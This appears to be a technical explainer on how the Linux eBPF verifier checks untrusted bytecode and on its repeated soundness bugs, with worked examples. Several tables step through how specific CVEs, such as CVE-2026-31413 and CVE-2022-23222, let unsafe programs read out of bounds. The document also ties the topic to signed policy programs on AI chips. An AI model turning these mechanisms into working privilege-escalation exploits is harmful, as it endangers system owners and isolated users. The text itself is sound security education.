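# Verifier soundness bugs in eBPF and other sandboxed kernel bytecode, and what they imply for signed policy programs on AI chips

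## How a kernel runs bytecode it does not trust

eBPF is a part of the Linux kernel that lets users load small programs into the kernel and run them there. The kernel is the core of the operating system: it controls the hardware, divides memory among applications and keeps one user's files and processes away from another's. An outside program in that position could undo all of this, so a component of the kernel, the verifier, analyses every eBPF program before it runs and accepts or rejects it. The programs arrive as bytecode, which means instructions for an abstract machine rather than for any particular processor. If the verifier accepts a program that breaks the safety rules, the person who loaded it may gain control of the kernel. This has happened repeatedly since 2017.

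### From packet filter to eBPF

Kernels first ran untrusted bytecode for network monitoring. Ordinary applications run in user space, where the processor confines each one to its own memory, and they reach the kernel only through system calls. The kernel therefore has to copy packets to a monitoring tool in user space, which discards most of them. Mogul, Rashid and Accetta (1987) described how sorting packets in user space required extra system calls and switches between processes, and moved the sorting into the kernel.

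*The BSD Packet Filter* (McCanne and Jacobson, 1993) introduced the version that gave BPF its name. A BPF filter is a function that takes a packet and returns how much of it to keep, with zero meaning none. The kernel runs the filter on the packet where the network hardware put it, before copying anything. Rejecting a packet took about 5 microseconds whatever its size, while Sun's rival system, which copied packets before filtering them, took about 450 microseconds for a large one.

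Filters of this kind are programs for a very small machine with one working register, one index register and a little scratch memory. A filter that accepts only Internet Protocol (IP) packets needs four instructions. The first loads the two bytes at offset 12, where Ethernet records the packet's type, the second compares them with the code for IP, and the other two return a non-zero number on a match and zero otherwise. A kernel can run untrusted filters because the language can express so little. A filter can name a position in the packet or a scratch slot, but not an address in kernel memory. The machine checks packet positions as the filter runs, and a load past the end of the packet stops the filter and discards the packet.

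According to Starovoitov (2015), in *BPF*, Linux adopted BPF in 1997 and first used it for the capture tool tcpdump. Alexei Starovoitov also created the extended version, eBPF, which he first proposed in 2013. Corbet (2014), in *The BPF system call API, version 14*, described the new system call just before it was accepted, when users could load programs but not yet attach them to anything. The system call was released in Linux 3.18 in December 2014. The older language is now called classic BPF, or cBPF. The Linux manual's *bpf(2)* page presents eBPF as an extension of cBPF, but Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, call that a misconception and argue that the developers chose the name only for familiarity.

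The motive had also changed. Companies with large fleets of servers want to alter how the kernel handles packets or schedules work, but changing the kernel is slow. Gbadamosi and colleagues estimate that rolling out a new kernel across a fleet takes weeks or months, because each machine has to stop its work and reboot. Kernel modules, the traditional add-ons, avoid the reboot, but they are ordinary C code with full access to the kernel, and a mistake in one can crash the server. eBPF programs run nearly as fast as modules, and the kernel checks them for safety before running them. *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports a talk in which Starovoitov described how Facebook used a BPF program in the network driver to absorb an attack of 500 gigabits per second.

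### One program, from source to running code

The Linux manual includes a complete example that counts incoming packets by protocol. In plain notation its bytecode comes to twelve instructions:

```
 1   r6 = r1                  (r1 points to the program's input)
 2   r0 = protocol byte of the packet
 3   stack[-4] = r0           (four bytes)
 4   r2 = r10                 (r10 points to the top of the stack)
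 5   r2 = r2 - 4
 6   r1 = the map
 7   r0 = map_lookup(r1, r2)
 8   if r0 == 0, go to 11
 9   r1 = 1
10   add r1 to the counter at r0   (eight bytes)
11   r0 = 0
12   return r0
```

Before the program runs, an ordinary application creates a map, a kernel data store that BPF programs and user space can share. This map is an array of 256 eight-byte counters, one for each possible protocol number. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that identifies the map, and the application puts that number into instruction 6.

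The manual's bytecode was written by hand, but developers more often write a restricted form of C and compile it with clang. The kernel does not trust the compiler, since an attacker could have written the bytes directly, so the verifier checks only the bytecode. As a result, correct programs from honest developers can be rejected. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) includes a correct two-function C program that fails verification when clang compiles it without optimisation, because the verifier ends up treating an address as a plain number.

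The application then passes the instructions to the kernel through the bpf() system call, together with a program type, here "socket filter". The type determines what input the program will receive and which helpers (kernel functions open to BPF programs) it may call. The type also limits the damage a program is allowed to do. According to Starovoitov, programs on kernel tracepoints can read any kernel data but change none of it, while networking programs may rewrite or drop packets but not modify the kernel's own state.

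The verifier simulates the program and records what kind of value each register holds. After instruction 2, r0 holds a number between 0 and 255. Instruction 3 writes four bytes of the stack, so the verifier marks those bytes as initialised. At instruction 7, the verifier looks up the kernel's declaration of map_lookup, which requires a map in r1 and a pointer in r2 to enough readable bytes for the map's key. The key is four bytes, so the call passes. If the application had created the map with eight-byte keys, the same call would read past the top of the stack, and the verifier would reject the program.

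The helper returns either a pointer to a counter or zero, and the verifier gives r0 a type that covers both. A program may not read or write through that type. Instruction 8 checks whether r0 is zero, so the verifier simulates two paths. On the path where r0 is zero, the program skips the addition. On the other path, r0 becomes a pointer to eight bytes, the same eight that instruction 10 accesses. Without instruction 8 the program would fail verification, even though this lookup can never return zero, because a one-byte protocol number is always a valid index into an array of 256 counters.

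After the verifier accepts a program, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates its bytecode into machine code for the host processor. Gbadamosi and colleagues describe the translation as mostly one machine instruction per bytecode instruction, with no extra checks inserted. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) emphasises that safety then depends on the JIT compiler preserving exactly the behaviour that the verifier approved. If the compiler is missing or switched off, an interpreter in the kernel runs the bytecode instead.

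Finally, the application attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel where an event triggers the program. In the example, the hook is a network socket, and the kernel runs the twelve instructions once for each packet that reaches the socket. The application reads the counters from the map each second and prints them.

When the program runs, the kernel relies on the verifier's one analysis. The hook relies on the verifier having checked the program against the kind of input the hook supplies. The helper map_lookup relies on it having checked that r2 points to four readable bytes. Starovoitov contrasts this with WebAssembly, the bytecode that browsers run, where the surrounding sandbox restricts the code during execution, which slows it down; in BPF there are "practically no run-time checks". The verifier in turn depends on the kernel developers, who declare by hand what each helper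 expects and returns. If a declaration is wrong, the verifier can reach a wrong result even when its own logic is correct.

### What the verifier forbids

The kernel document *eBPF verifier* sets out most of the rules. A program may read and write memory only through registers that hold a valid kind of pointer, such as a pointer to its stack, its input or a map value, and every access must be correctly aligned and stay within that object's bounds. The verifier therefore rejects a program that writes four bytes into a one-byte map value. A program also may not read a register or stack slot before writing to it, because leftover data could belong to someone else. After a helper call, the verifier treats r1 to r5 as unwritten, which is why instruction 9 above sets r1 again.

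Programs loaded by users without administrator rights also must not leak kernel addresses, because an attacker could use them to aim an illegal write. For this reason, the verifier rejects pointer arithmetic in its stricter mode. According to the Linux manual, unprivileged users also may not store kernel pointers in maps.

A program may call only the helper functions available to its program type, and it must pass arguments of the declared types. If a helper gives the program a reference to a kernel object such as a socket, the program must release the reference before it exits.

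The last rule is termination, because a program that never finishes would hang the part of the kernel that called it. At first the verifier rejected every program with a loop. Corbet (2018) noted in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* that this excluded a wide range of useful programs, and developers got around the ban by having the compiler write out the loop body repeatedly. In June 2019 Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, submitted a patch that let the verifier simulate every iteration of a loop instead. The verifier itself always stops because it rejects a program if it has processed one million instructions without finishing, as a reader pointed out in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"*.

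### Soundness and precision

A program is safe if it obeys the rules in every possible execution. A checker is sound if it accepts only safe programs. It is more precise the fewer safe programs it rejects, and perfectly precise if it rejects none. A soundness bug is an error that makes the checker accept an unsafe program.

The same idea applies to each step of the analysis. The verifier usually cannot predict the exact number in a register, so it keeps an abstract value, for example the interval [2, 6], which stands for a set of possible numbers. Let γ(a) be the set that the abstract value a stands for, let f be the real operation (say, addition) and g the verifier's version of it on abstract values. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, give the condition for g to be sound:

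f(γ(a₁), γ(a₂)) ⊆ γ(g(a₁, a₂))

The set of results the verifier predicts must include every result that can occur. If a register lies in [2, 6] and the program adds 10, the prediction [12, 16] is sound. [0, 100] is also sound, but wider than necessary. [12, 15] is unsound because 6 + 10 = 16 falls outside it, and a later bounds check that relies on 15 as the maximum may approve an access one byte out of bounds.

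The verifier rejects safe programs when it predicts too wide a range for a value. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two consecutive records in an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800, and the second may use the remaining 800 − n, so the second record never ends past byte 800. But the verifier keeps a separate interval for each quantity and doesn't record that the second record's starting point and length always sum to 800. It adds [0, 800] for the starting point to [0, 800] for the length, gets [0, 1600], and rejects the program.

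No verifier that always finishes can be both sound and perfectly precise for programs in general. The rules require termination, so a verifier that accepted exactly the safe programs could be used to decide whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The limit would remain without the termination rule, because appending a forbidden write to the end of any computation makes a program that is unsafe exactly when the computation halts.

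The theorem does not rule out an exact verifier for eBPF, because an eBPF program has finite memory and a checker could in principle try every state. But there are too many states to try in practice. The ten writable 64-bit registers alone have 2⁶⁴⁰ possible contents, without counting the stack or the maps. A verifier that has to answer while the user waits must therefore approximate, and a sound approximation rejects some safe programs.

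Those rejections cause enough trouble that developers keep pressing for a more precise verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage in which valid programs of Cilium, a networking and policy tool for containers, failed verification after a machine rebooted, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. But changes that let the verifier accept more safe programs usually add code to it, and an error in that code can make the verifier unsound.

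### What one wrong acceptance costs

Processors run code in at least two modes. Code in user mode can access only the memory that the kernel has assigned to it. eBPF programs run in kernel mode, where code can access everything the kernel can and no lower layer of the operating system can stop it, although a virtual machine still has its host underneath. Kernel memory also records which user each process belongs to, so a single accepted program that can write outside its permitted area may be able to change that record and give an ordinary process administrator privileges.

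Security engineers call this local privilege escalation: a user who can already run code on a machine gains rights they were not given, typically those of root, the Linux administrator. How much a verifier bug matters depends on who may load programs. Someone who already has all of root's powers gains little by deceiving the verifier, while a user with none of them gains control of the whole machine. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. CAP_SYS_MODULE allows its holder to load kernel modules. CAP_BPF covers various BPF operations. CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN together are enough for useful networking programs, and CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON, which permits reading kernel memory, are enough for tracing programs.

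A system's trusted computing base is all the code and hardware whose failure can break its security guarantee. For eBPF it includes the verifier, the JIT compiler or interpreter, the helpers and maps, the rest of the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the processor. It excludes clang as the compiler of BPF programs, because the verifier checks clang's output. A bug in even a small component can break the guarantee. Cai and colleagues examined a proof checker of about five thousand lines, which another project had designed to help the verifier accept more safe programs, and concluded that a single bug in it could compromise the entire kernel.

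Some proposals for governing AI hardware would load small signed programs onto AI chips to determine which operations a chip permits. As with kernel bytecode, this raises the question of what the chip must establish about an outside program before running it.

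## How the verifier bounds numbers, and how that arithmetic has gone wrong

Much of the verifier's work is bounding the numbers a program uses. A program might read a byte from a packet and use it as an index into a map. The machine will access whatever address results, so the verifier has to work out how large the number can get before it approves the access. Several of the most serious eBPF vulnerabilities since 2017 came from slightly wrong rules for calculating these bounds.

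### What the verifier records about a register

According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, as of Linux 7.1-rc1 the verifier keeps five abstract values for each register that holds a number, and four of them are intervals.

The verifier keeps two intervals for the whole 64-bit register, one unsigned and one signed, because programs can read the same bits either way. Unsigned values run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Signed values are negative when the top bit is 1. A register of 64 ones is therefore 2⁶⁴ − 1 when read as unsigned, and it is −1 when read as signed. One interval can be informative when the other rules out nothing. *CVE-2020-8835* (Paul, 2020) gives the example of a register that holds either −1 or 0. Its signed interval, [−1, 0], contains only those two values, but its unsigned interval has to run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1.

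The other two intervals describe the lower 32 bits, again as an unsigned and as a signed number. The verifier needs them because eBPF's 32-bit arithmetic and comparison instructions read only the lower half of a register.

The fifth abstract value is a tristate number, or tnum, which records each bit as known 0, known 1 or unknown. The kernel stores it as a pair (v, m). The mask m has a 1 wherever the bit is unknown, and the value v has a 1 wherever the bit is certainly 1. No bit may have a 1 in both. Writing & for bitwise AND and ~ for flipping every bit, the pair stands for this set of numbers:

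γ(v, m) = { x : x & ~m = v }

The tnum 01x0, where x marks the unknown bit, is the pair (0100, 0010) and represents a value that is either 4 or 6. Tnums can express facts that intervals can't, such as that the lowest three bits are 0 after a program multiplies an index by eight.

The register's actual value must fit all five descriptions, so the verifier can use each one to tighten the others. If the interval is [2, 6] and the tnum is 01x0, the verifier can raise the lower bound to 4. But it passes only rough information between descriptions, such as the tnum's smallest and largest members, so it misses some chances to tighten them. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of the interval [10, 14] with the tnum 1x0x, which stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both, but the verifier stops at [10, 13] and leaves the tnum unchanged, which is sound but less precise than it could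 be.

### Adding numbers with unknown bits

Intervals are easy to add as long as nothing overflows, but tnums are harder because of carries. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* that a single unknown bit can make every bit of a sum unknown. This happens when one number is all ones and the other is either 0 or 1. Adding 0 leaves all ones, while adding 1 carries through the whole register and leaves all zeros.

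The kernel nevertheless adds two tnums P and Q with a handful of ordinary machine operations and no loop over the bits. Here the sum is 01x0 (4 or 6) plus the known number 0010 (2), so P = (0100, 0010) and Q = (0010, 0000):

```
sv = P.v + Q.v            0110    the sum if every unknown bit is 0
sm = P.m + Q.m            0010
S  = sv + sm              1000    the sum if every unknown bit is 1
d  = S xor sv             1110    positions where the two sums differ
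u  = d | P.m | Q.m        1110    unknown bits of the result
R  = (sv & ~u, u)         (0000, 1110), which is xxx0
```

Setting every unknown bit to 0 produces the fewest carries of any possible sum, and setting every unknown bit to 1 produces the most. A carry that occurs in the first sum therefore occurs in every possible sum, and a carry that is missing from the second occurs in none. This means a bit of the result can vary only where an input bit is unknown or where the carries of the two extreme sums differ, and u marks exactly those positions.

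In the example, the true results are 6 (0110) and 8 (1000), which differ in their first three bits. The tightest possible tnum is therefore xxx0, which stands for all eight even numbers from 0 to 14. The interval is [6, 8], so the tnum and the interval together leave only 6 and 8.

The Linux kernel document *eBPF verifier* uses the example of a byte loaded from memory, which the verifier represents as (0x0; 0xff). ORing that with 0x40 gives (0x40; 0xbf), and then adding 1 gives (0x0; 0x1ff), because a carry may reach the ninth bit.

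The 2021 paper proved this addition sound and as precise as any tnum addition can be. It could not prove the same of the kernel's multiplication, and replaced it with a version it could prove sound. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) has since made that version more precise. Division was harder still, and in 2021 the verifier marked every bit of a quotient's tnum as unknown.

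### How a comparison permits a memory access

Arithmetic mostly widens the verifier's estimate of a number, while comparisons narrow it. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier raises the unsigned minimum to 9 on the path where the test succeeds and lowers the unsigned maximum to 8 on the path where it fails.

Suppose r0 points to the start of a 64-byte map value and the program wants to use a packet byte as an index into it:

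```
1   r1 = byte from the packet      r1 is in [0, 255]
2   if r1 > 63, exit               r1 is in [0, 63] from here on
3   r0 = r0 + r1                   r0 is 0 to 63 bytes into the value
4   r2 = byte at r0                the last byte it can reach is 63
```

Instruction 2 keeps every possible read inside the value. Without it, r0 could point as far as byte 255, and the verifier would reject instruction 4. The limit of 63 is right only for one-byte reads, and an eight-byte read would need a limit of 56. A programmer could also replace the comparison with r1 & 63, which clears all but the lowest six bits. The tnum then shows that r1 cannot exceed 63, and the verifier lowers the interval's maximum to match.

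The verifier analyses both outcomes of a comparison unless it can show that one is impossible. If it analyses an impossible outcome, its five descriptions of a register can contradict each other. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a register whose interval is [0, 15] but whose tnum shows that it is exactly 15. An older verifier checked only the interval, so it analysed the path on which a test for "at most 10" succeeds. On that path it cut the interval to [0, 10], then raised the lower bound to 15 because of the tnum, leaving [15, 10]. It then discarded the register's bounds and went on analysing code that could never run. This can make it reject a safe program for an access the program never makes. Developers patched cases of this kind over more than three years, in kernels from 5.19 to 7.1.

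Unsound rules do the opposite damage: a comparison like instruction 2 seems to guarantee something it doesn't.

### CVE-2026-31413: the verifier records 0, the machine holds 8

Researchers and vendors give each publicly known vulnerability a CVE number, made up of the year and a serial number. CVE-2026-31413 came from a change meant to stop the verifier from rejecting a correct program.

The program belonged to Cilium, the container networking tool. Part of its source code returned the error code −134 if an earlier call had failed and 0 otherwise. The clang compiler replaced the branch with two bitwise operations. It shifted the earlier result right by 31 places, copying the sign bit into every position, which leaves −1 (all ones) for a negative number and 0 for any other. Then it applied AND with −134, which gives −134 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the compiled code was correct.

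The verifier could not record "0 or −134" exactly. In 32 bits −134 is 0xffffff7a, so the tnum for the pair was (0x0; 0xffffff7a), which has 29 unknown bits and more than 500 million members. One member is −136, a different error code that the program tested for later. The verifier followed the branch for −136, which could never run, found an invalid memory access there, and rejected the program.

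Starovoitov (2026), in *[PATCH 6.19 099/844] bpf*, solved this by splitting the analysis in two. When the verifier reaches an AND with a constant K and the register's signed interval is [−1, 0], it now makes two copies of its state, one with the register at exactly −1 and the other at exactly 0, so no estimate is needed. The −1 copy processes the AND as usual. The 0 copy skips to the next instruction, which saves a little work and is safe because 0 AND K is always 0.

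The patch applied the same treatment to OR, where a similar compiler pattern exists, although the Cilium failure it quotes involved only AND. Skipping the instruction is wrong for OR because 0 OR K is K, as explained in *CVE-2026-31413* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. In the copy that skips the instruction, the verifier records 0 while the machine holds K.

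Let K be 8, and let r0 point to an 8-byte map value, which occupies bytes 0 to 7. Register r6 starts as an arbitrary number read from memory. The table shows the case where r6 is not negative.

| Step | Verifier's record | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Shift r6 right by 63, copying the sign bit | r6 = 0 | r6 = 0 |
| r6 = r6 OR 8 | skipped, so r6 = 0 | r6 = 8 |
| Exit if r6 is negative | continues | continues |
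| r0 = r0 + r6 | r0 is at byte 0 | r0 is at byte 8 |
| Read 8 bytes at r0 | bytes 0 to 7, accepted | bytes 8 to 15 |

The whole read lies beyond the end of the value. The exit in the third step is needed for the −1 copy, because −1 OR 8 is still −1. Without that exit, the verifier would correctly reject the program for reading before the start of the value.

The fix starts the 0 copy at the OR instruction instead of after it, so the verifier computes 0 OR 8 itself and gets 8. The same change would give the right answer for any other operation. Daniel Wade, who wrote the fix, also added tests to *selftests/bpf* (Wade, 2026). In these tests, OR with 8 on an 8-byte value must fail verification, while OR with 4 and AND with 4 must still pass.

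Starovoitov's change reached the stable kernels, the maintained release series that most people run, at the end of February 2026. Wade posted his tests on 14 March. In between, the error shipped in versions 6.12.75 to 6.12.79, 6.18.16 to 6.18.20 and 6.19.6 to 6.19.10. OSV rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and describes the mismatch as exploitable. Who could exploit it depends on which users the system allows to load eBPF programs.

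### The same kind of error since 2017

CVE-2017-16995 involved two instructions that load a 32-bit constant into a 64-bit register. The 64-bit version sign-extends the constant, filling the upper half of the register with copies of the constant's top bit. The 32-bit version fills the upper half with zeros. The verifier applied sign extension to both, so if a program loaded 0xffffffff with the 32-bit version, the verifier recorded −1 while the register held 4,294,967,295. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the error in December 2017. It affected kernels from the 4.4 series up to 4.14.8, and exploits published the following year gave ordinary users root on Ubuntu 16.04.

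CVE-2020-8835 concerned comparisons on the lower half (32 bits) of a register. In 2020 the verifier did not track separate bounds for that half, so it could infer very little from a 32-bit comparison and rejected some safe programs. Developers added a function to infer more from the 64-bit bounds. It took the lower 32 bits of the minimum and maximum and treated them as the minimum and maximum of the lower half.

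The verifier can use the lower halves of a register's two bounds to bound the lower half of its value only if the upper half is the same in both bounds. Suppose a 64-bit register lies between 1 and 2³² + 1. The lower half of both bounds is 1, so the verifier treated the register's lower half as exactly 1. But the register could hold 2, whose lower half is 2. The lower half could have any value, because counting from 1 to 2³² + 1 passes through all of them.

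Manfred Paul, a member of the hacking team RedRocket, found the error and won $30,000 at the Pwn2Own contest in 2020 by using it to go from standard user to root. Beattie (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, traced it to a commit titled "Provide better register bounds after jmp32 instructions", which was in the 5.5 kernels and had been copied into the 5.4 stable series. According to MITRE's *CVE-2020-8835* (2020), the affected 5.4 releases were 5.4.7 to 5.4.28, and the fix reached the newer series in 5.5.14 and 5.6.1. The BPF maintainers recommended that stable kernels revert the commit.

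The Linux kernel's commit log dates the replacement for the flawed code, John Fastabend's "do explicit ALU32 bounds tracking", to 30 March 2020, the day Beattie announced the flaw. ALU32 refers to 32-bit arithmetic and logic instructions. The change gave the lower half of each register its own two intervals. The verifier now had to keep the 32-bit and 64-bit intervals consistent through every operation, and several of the new rules were wrong.

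One was the rule for OR. The bug report *[CVE-2020-27194] Linux kernel* includes the verifier's log for a register between 1 and 25,769,803,777, which is 6 × 2³² + 1. After an OR with 0, which changes nothing, the verifier cut both bounds to 32 bits and recorded the range of the register's lower half as [1, 1]. This repeats the odometer mistake in new code. Simon Scannell found CVE-2020-27194 in 2020 and showed that it allowed local privilege escalation. It affected kernels from 5.7 until 5.8.15.

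CVE-2021-31440 was a bug in the function that derives 32-bit bounds from 64-bit ones. Lucas Leong of the Zero Day Initiative described it in *CVE-2021-31440* (2021). For signed numbers, the function correctly updated the 32-bit bounds only if both 64-bit bounds fitted into 32 bits. For unsigned numbers, it tested each bound separately. If the 64-bit bounds were 1 and 2³², the minimum fitted, so the verifier recorded that the register's lower half was at least 1, although the lower half of 2³² is 0.

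The signed version had the same fault until December 2020, when a fix corrected it but left the unsigned version unchanged. Paul also found the unsigned fault, which affected kernels from 5.7 on. He demonstrated it by breaking out of a container managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs applications from many customers or teams on shared machines. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so an attacker who compromises the kernel can bypass the isolation between them.

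CVE-2021-3490 arose because, in some cases, neither of two verifier functions updated a register's 32-bit bounds. When the verifier processes AND, OR or XOR, one function updates the 32-bit bounds and another the 64-bit bounds. If the lower halves of both inputs were known exactly, the 32-bit function returned without doing anything, because the 64-bit function was supposed to set all the bounds. But the 64-bit function did so only if all 64 bits were known. For example, if a register's lower half was 1 and its upper half was unknown, AND with 2³² + 2 gave a lower half of 0 in the machine, while the verifier's 32-bit interval kept the old value of 1. According to the *CVE-2021-3490* entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, attackers could use the error to read and write outside an object's bounds and from there run arbitrary code in the kernel. Paul had used it for his second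 Pwn2Own win, in 2021.

### Fixes that introduced new errors

Linux developers usually end the description of a fix by naming the commit that introduced the bug, so readers can trace a vulnerability to the change that caused it and see why that change was made. Vulners' *CVE-2021-3490* lists two sources for that vulnerability. Fastabend's 32-bit tracking introduced the AND and OR errors in Linux 5.7, and a commit titled "Fix a verifier failure with xor" introduced the XOR error in 5.10.

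| Change | Why developers made it | Error it contained | Kernels affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better bounds after 32-bit comparisons | The verifier rejected safe programs | CVE-2020-8835 | 5.4.7 to 5.4.28; 5.5 before 5.5.14; 5.6 before 5.6.1 |
| Separate 32-bit intervals | Replacement for the rule above | CVE-2020-27194, CVE-2021-31440, and CVE-2021-3490 for AND and OR | from 5.7 |
| Fix for a verifier failure with XOR | The verifier rejected a safe program | CVE-2021-3490 for XOR | from 5.10; fixed in 5.10.37, 5.11.21 and 5.12.4 |
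| Check on the return values of security hooks | A program could crash the kernel | CVE-2026-72111 | 6.12 to 6.12.102; 6.13 to 6.18.39; 6.19 to 7.1.4 |
| Splitting −1 and 0 into two cases | The verifier rejected a Cilium program | CVE-2026-31413 | 6.12.75 to 6.12.79; 6.18.16 to 6.18.20; 6.19.6 to 6.19.10 |

*[CVE-2021-45402] eBPF verifier bug* describes another failure in passing bounds between the two widths. After a 32-bit instruction, the verifier copied the 32-bit bounds into the 64-bit ones. If it could not do this exactly, it set wide bounds and relied on a later step to refine them from the tnum. In one place the code omitted that step.

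CVE-2026-72111 is unusual among the bugs in the table because a security fix caused it. The Linux Security Module (LSM) framework has hooks throughout the kernel where security code can allow or refuse an operation. A hook usually returns 0 to allow it and a negative error code to refuse. BPF programs can attach to these hooks, and an unchecked return value once caused a kernel panic, a crash of the whole system, according to Xu (2026), in *[PATCH bpf 1/2] bpf*. In response, the developers added each hook's permitted range of return values to the verifier.

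Some programs also read the value that a hook has returned so far. When a program loads this value into a register, the verifier should replace the register's old range with the hook's permitted range. A bug made it record the overlap of the two ranges instead. Suppose a hook may return anything from −4095 to 0, and the register had held the constant 0. The overlap is [0, 0], so the verifier treated the register as 0 even if the program had loaded, say, −1. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) rates the bug's severity 8.8 out of 10 and says that the mismatch can bypass BPF's memory safety checks.

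Tristan Madani's fix adds one line. In Madani (2026), in *[PATCH] bpf*, the verifier marks the register as unknown before it applies the hook's range, as the neighbouring branch of the same function already did. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-72111*, Debian 13, with a 6.12 kernel, needed the patch, but the two releases before it did not, because their older kernels had never received the check on return values.

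Users of stable kernels received these errors as well as the repairs. Developers had copied the faulty rules behind CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2026-31413 into older, more conservative kernels as improvements.

The table can't give an error rate, because it contains only changes that went wrong and the verifier has had many others. It does show where the errors come from. Three of the five changes were meant to stop the verifier from rejecting safe programs, and a fourth replaced one of those three. Each worked by narrowing the verifier's estimates. The changes also came from experienced developers. Starovoitov, who created eBPF, wrote the patch that contained CVE-2026-31413.

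A redesign in April 2026 targeted one of the underlying causes, the need to keep several overlapping intervals consistent. According to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026), the BPF developer Eduard Zingerman introduced "circular numbers", which use a single range as both the signed and the unsigned interval. If all the 32-bit patterns are arranged in a circle, with 0 following all ones, each range is an arc, and the signed and unsigned readings differ only in where they cut the circle. The pair −1 and 0, which the old unsigned interval could not describe, is an arc of two neighbouring points.

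The redesign needed a correction almost at once. When the verifier tested whether one range lay inside another, it still compared their smallest and largest values. An arc that covers most of the circle can have the same smallest and largest values as the whole circle, even though it leaves a gap. A Linux kernel (2026) commit message gives the example of a register in the range 0x100 to 0x200, which lay entirely in such a gap but would still have passed the test. Zingerman's correction, dated 25 April, compares the arcs themselves. He checked the new comparison with a model checker, a tool that searches all of a program's possible behaviours for a violation.

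### Checking pointer arithmetic at run time

eBPF programs run almost without run-time checks, but there is an important exception. Paul writes that after a large number of verifier bugs, the kernel gained a feature called ALU sanitation, which repeats part of the verifier's work while the program runs. It applies when a program adds a number in a register to a pointer, or subtracts one.

While verifying the program, the kernel calculates a limit, the largest number that can safely be added to the pointer at that point. It then inserts a few instructions before the addition. These use the limit and the actual number in the register to compute a mask, which is 64 ones if the number is within the limit and 64 zeros if it is too large or negative. They then AND the number with the mask. A number within the limit is unchanged, and any other number becomes 0, so the pointer does not move. Since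 a 0 might lead somewhere unexpected later in the program, the verifier also analyses a path on which the number is 0.

In principle this catches a mismatch regardless of which rule caused it. In 2020 it failed to stop Paul because the limit was too high. The limit depended on how much room was left in the object, not on how large the verifier expected the number to be. In Paul's example, a pointer starts at the beginning of 4000 bytes of memory, and a register holds 2500 when the verifier believes it holds 1000. The first addition has a limit of 3999, so 2500 passes. The verifier now places the pointer at byte 1000 and sets the next limit to 2999. The program adds the same register again, 2500 passes again, and the pointer is at byte 5000, past the end of the memory. Each limit was safe only if the verifier had been right about every earlier addition, but the feature existed for cases where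 the verifier was wrong.

In April 2021, kernel developers tightened the limit to follow the verifier's own estimate of the number. With this change, the register in Paul's example would have become 0 at the first addition. But the new calculation had an error too. NVD's *CVE-2021-33200* reports that kernels up to 5.12.7 enforced incorrect limits in a corner case where the number being added changed the direction of the masking, and that an attacker could use this to become root.

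The feature guards only additions to pointers, but a wrong estimate can do harm elsewhere, for instance by causing the verifier to treat a branch as unreachable and leave it unchecked. The kernel also omits the masking for programs whose loader holds CAP_PERFMON. On systems where only such users load eBPF programs, nothing at run time guards against errors in the verifier's arithmetic.

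## Errors in tracking pointers, program paths and helper calls

Besides bounds on numbers, the verifier records which registers hold pointers and what they point to, which program paths it has already checked, and which memory each helper call may have changed. An error in any of these records can let an unsafe program through even if every bound is correct.

### What kind of pointer a register holds

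According to *eBPF verifier*, each register is unwritten, holds a number that cannot serve as a pointer, or holds a pointer of a specific type. The type determines what the program may do with the pointer. For example, a program may add numbers to a pointer to a map value, but not to the map pointer it needs to call the lookup helper.

The verifier keeps an extra record for packet pointers, because the length of a packet is unknown when the program is checked. The program receives one pointer to the packet's start and another to its end. To read the 14-byte Ethernet header, it adds 14 to the start pointer, compares the result with the end pointer, and exits if the result lies beyond the end. On the path that continues, the verifier treats 14 bytes as readable. The Linux verifier stores this number, called the pointer's range, alongside the pointer's type.

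As in the packet-counting program, a helper's result that may be zero (null) has a pointer-or-null type, and the program must compare it with zero before reading or writing through it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the program also must not do arithmetic on a map-value result before this test, because a failed lookup could then pass it. For example, if the program added 8 to a null result, the register would hold 8, which is neither zero nor a valid pointer.

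Programs often copy a pointer before they test it. The verifier therefore gives the copies a shared identifier, and when the program tests one copy, the verifier applies the result to all of them. This is sound only while the copies still hold the same value.

### A pointer type missing from a list

CVE-2022-23222, which a researcher using the name tr3e disclosed in January 2022, was a gap in the ban on doing arithmetic on a pointer before checking it for null. The verifier enforced the ban with a list of pointer types to refuse. *The Good, Bad and Compromisable Aspects of Linux eBPF* (Liber, 2022) showed that the list left out several pointer-or-null types. One of them was the type a program gets when it asks a helper to reserve space in a ring buffer (a queue for sending data to user space). The helper returns a pointer to the reserved memory, or zero if the buffer has no room.

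The table shows that case, with the result in r0 and a copy in r1.

| Step | Verifier's record | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| r0 = result of the helper | pointer or 0 | r0 = 0 |
| r1 = r0 | the same pointer or 0 | r1 = 0 |
| r1 = r1 + 1 | should reject, but accepts | r1 = 1 |
| Continue only if r0 is 0 | r0 = 0, so r1 = 0 | r0 = 0, r1 = 1 |

The verifier's recorded value now differs from the machine's value by one, or by more if the program adds a larger number in the third step.

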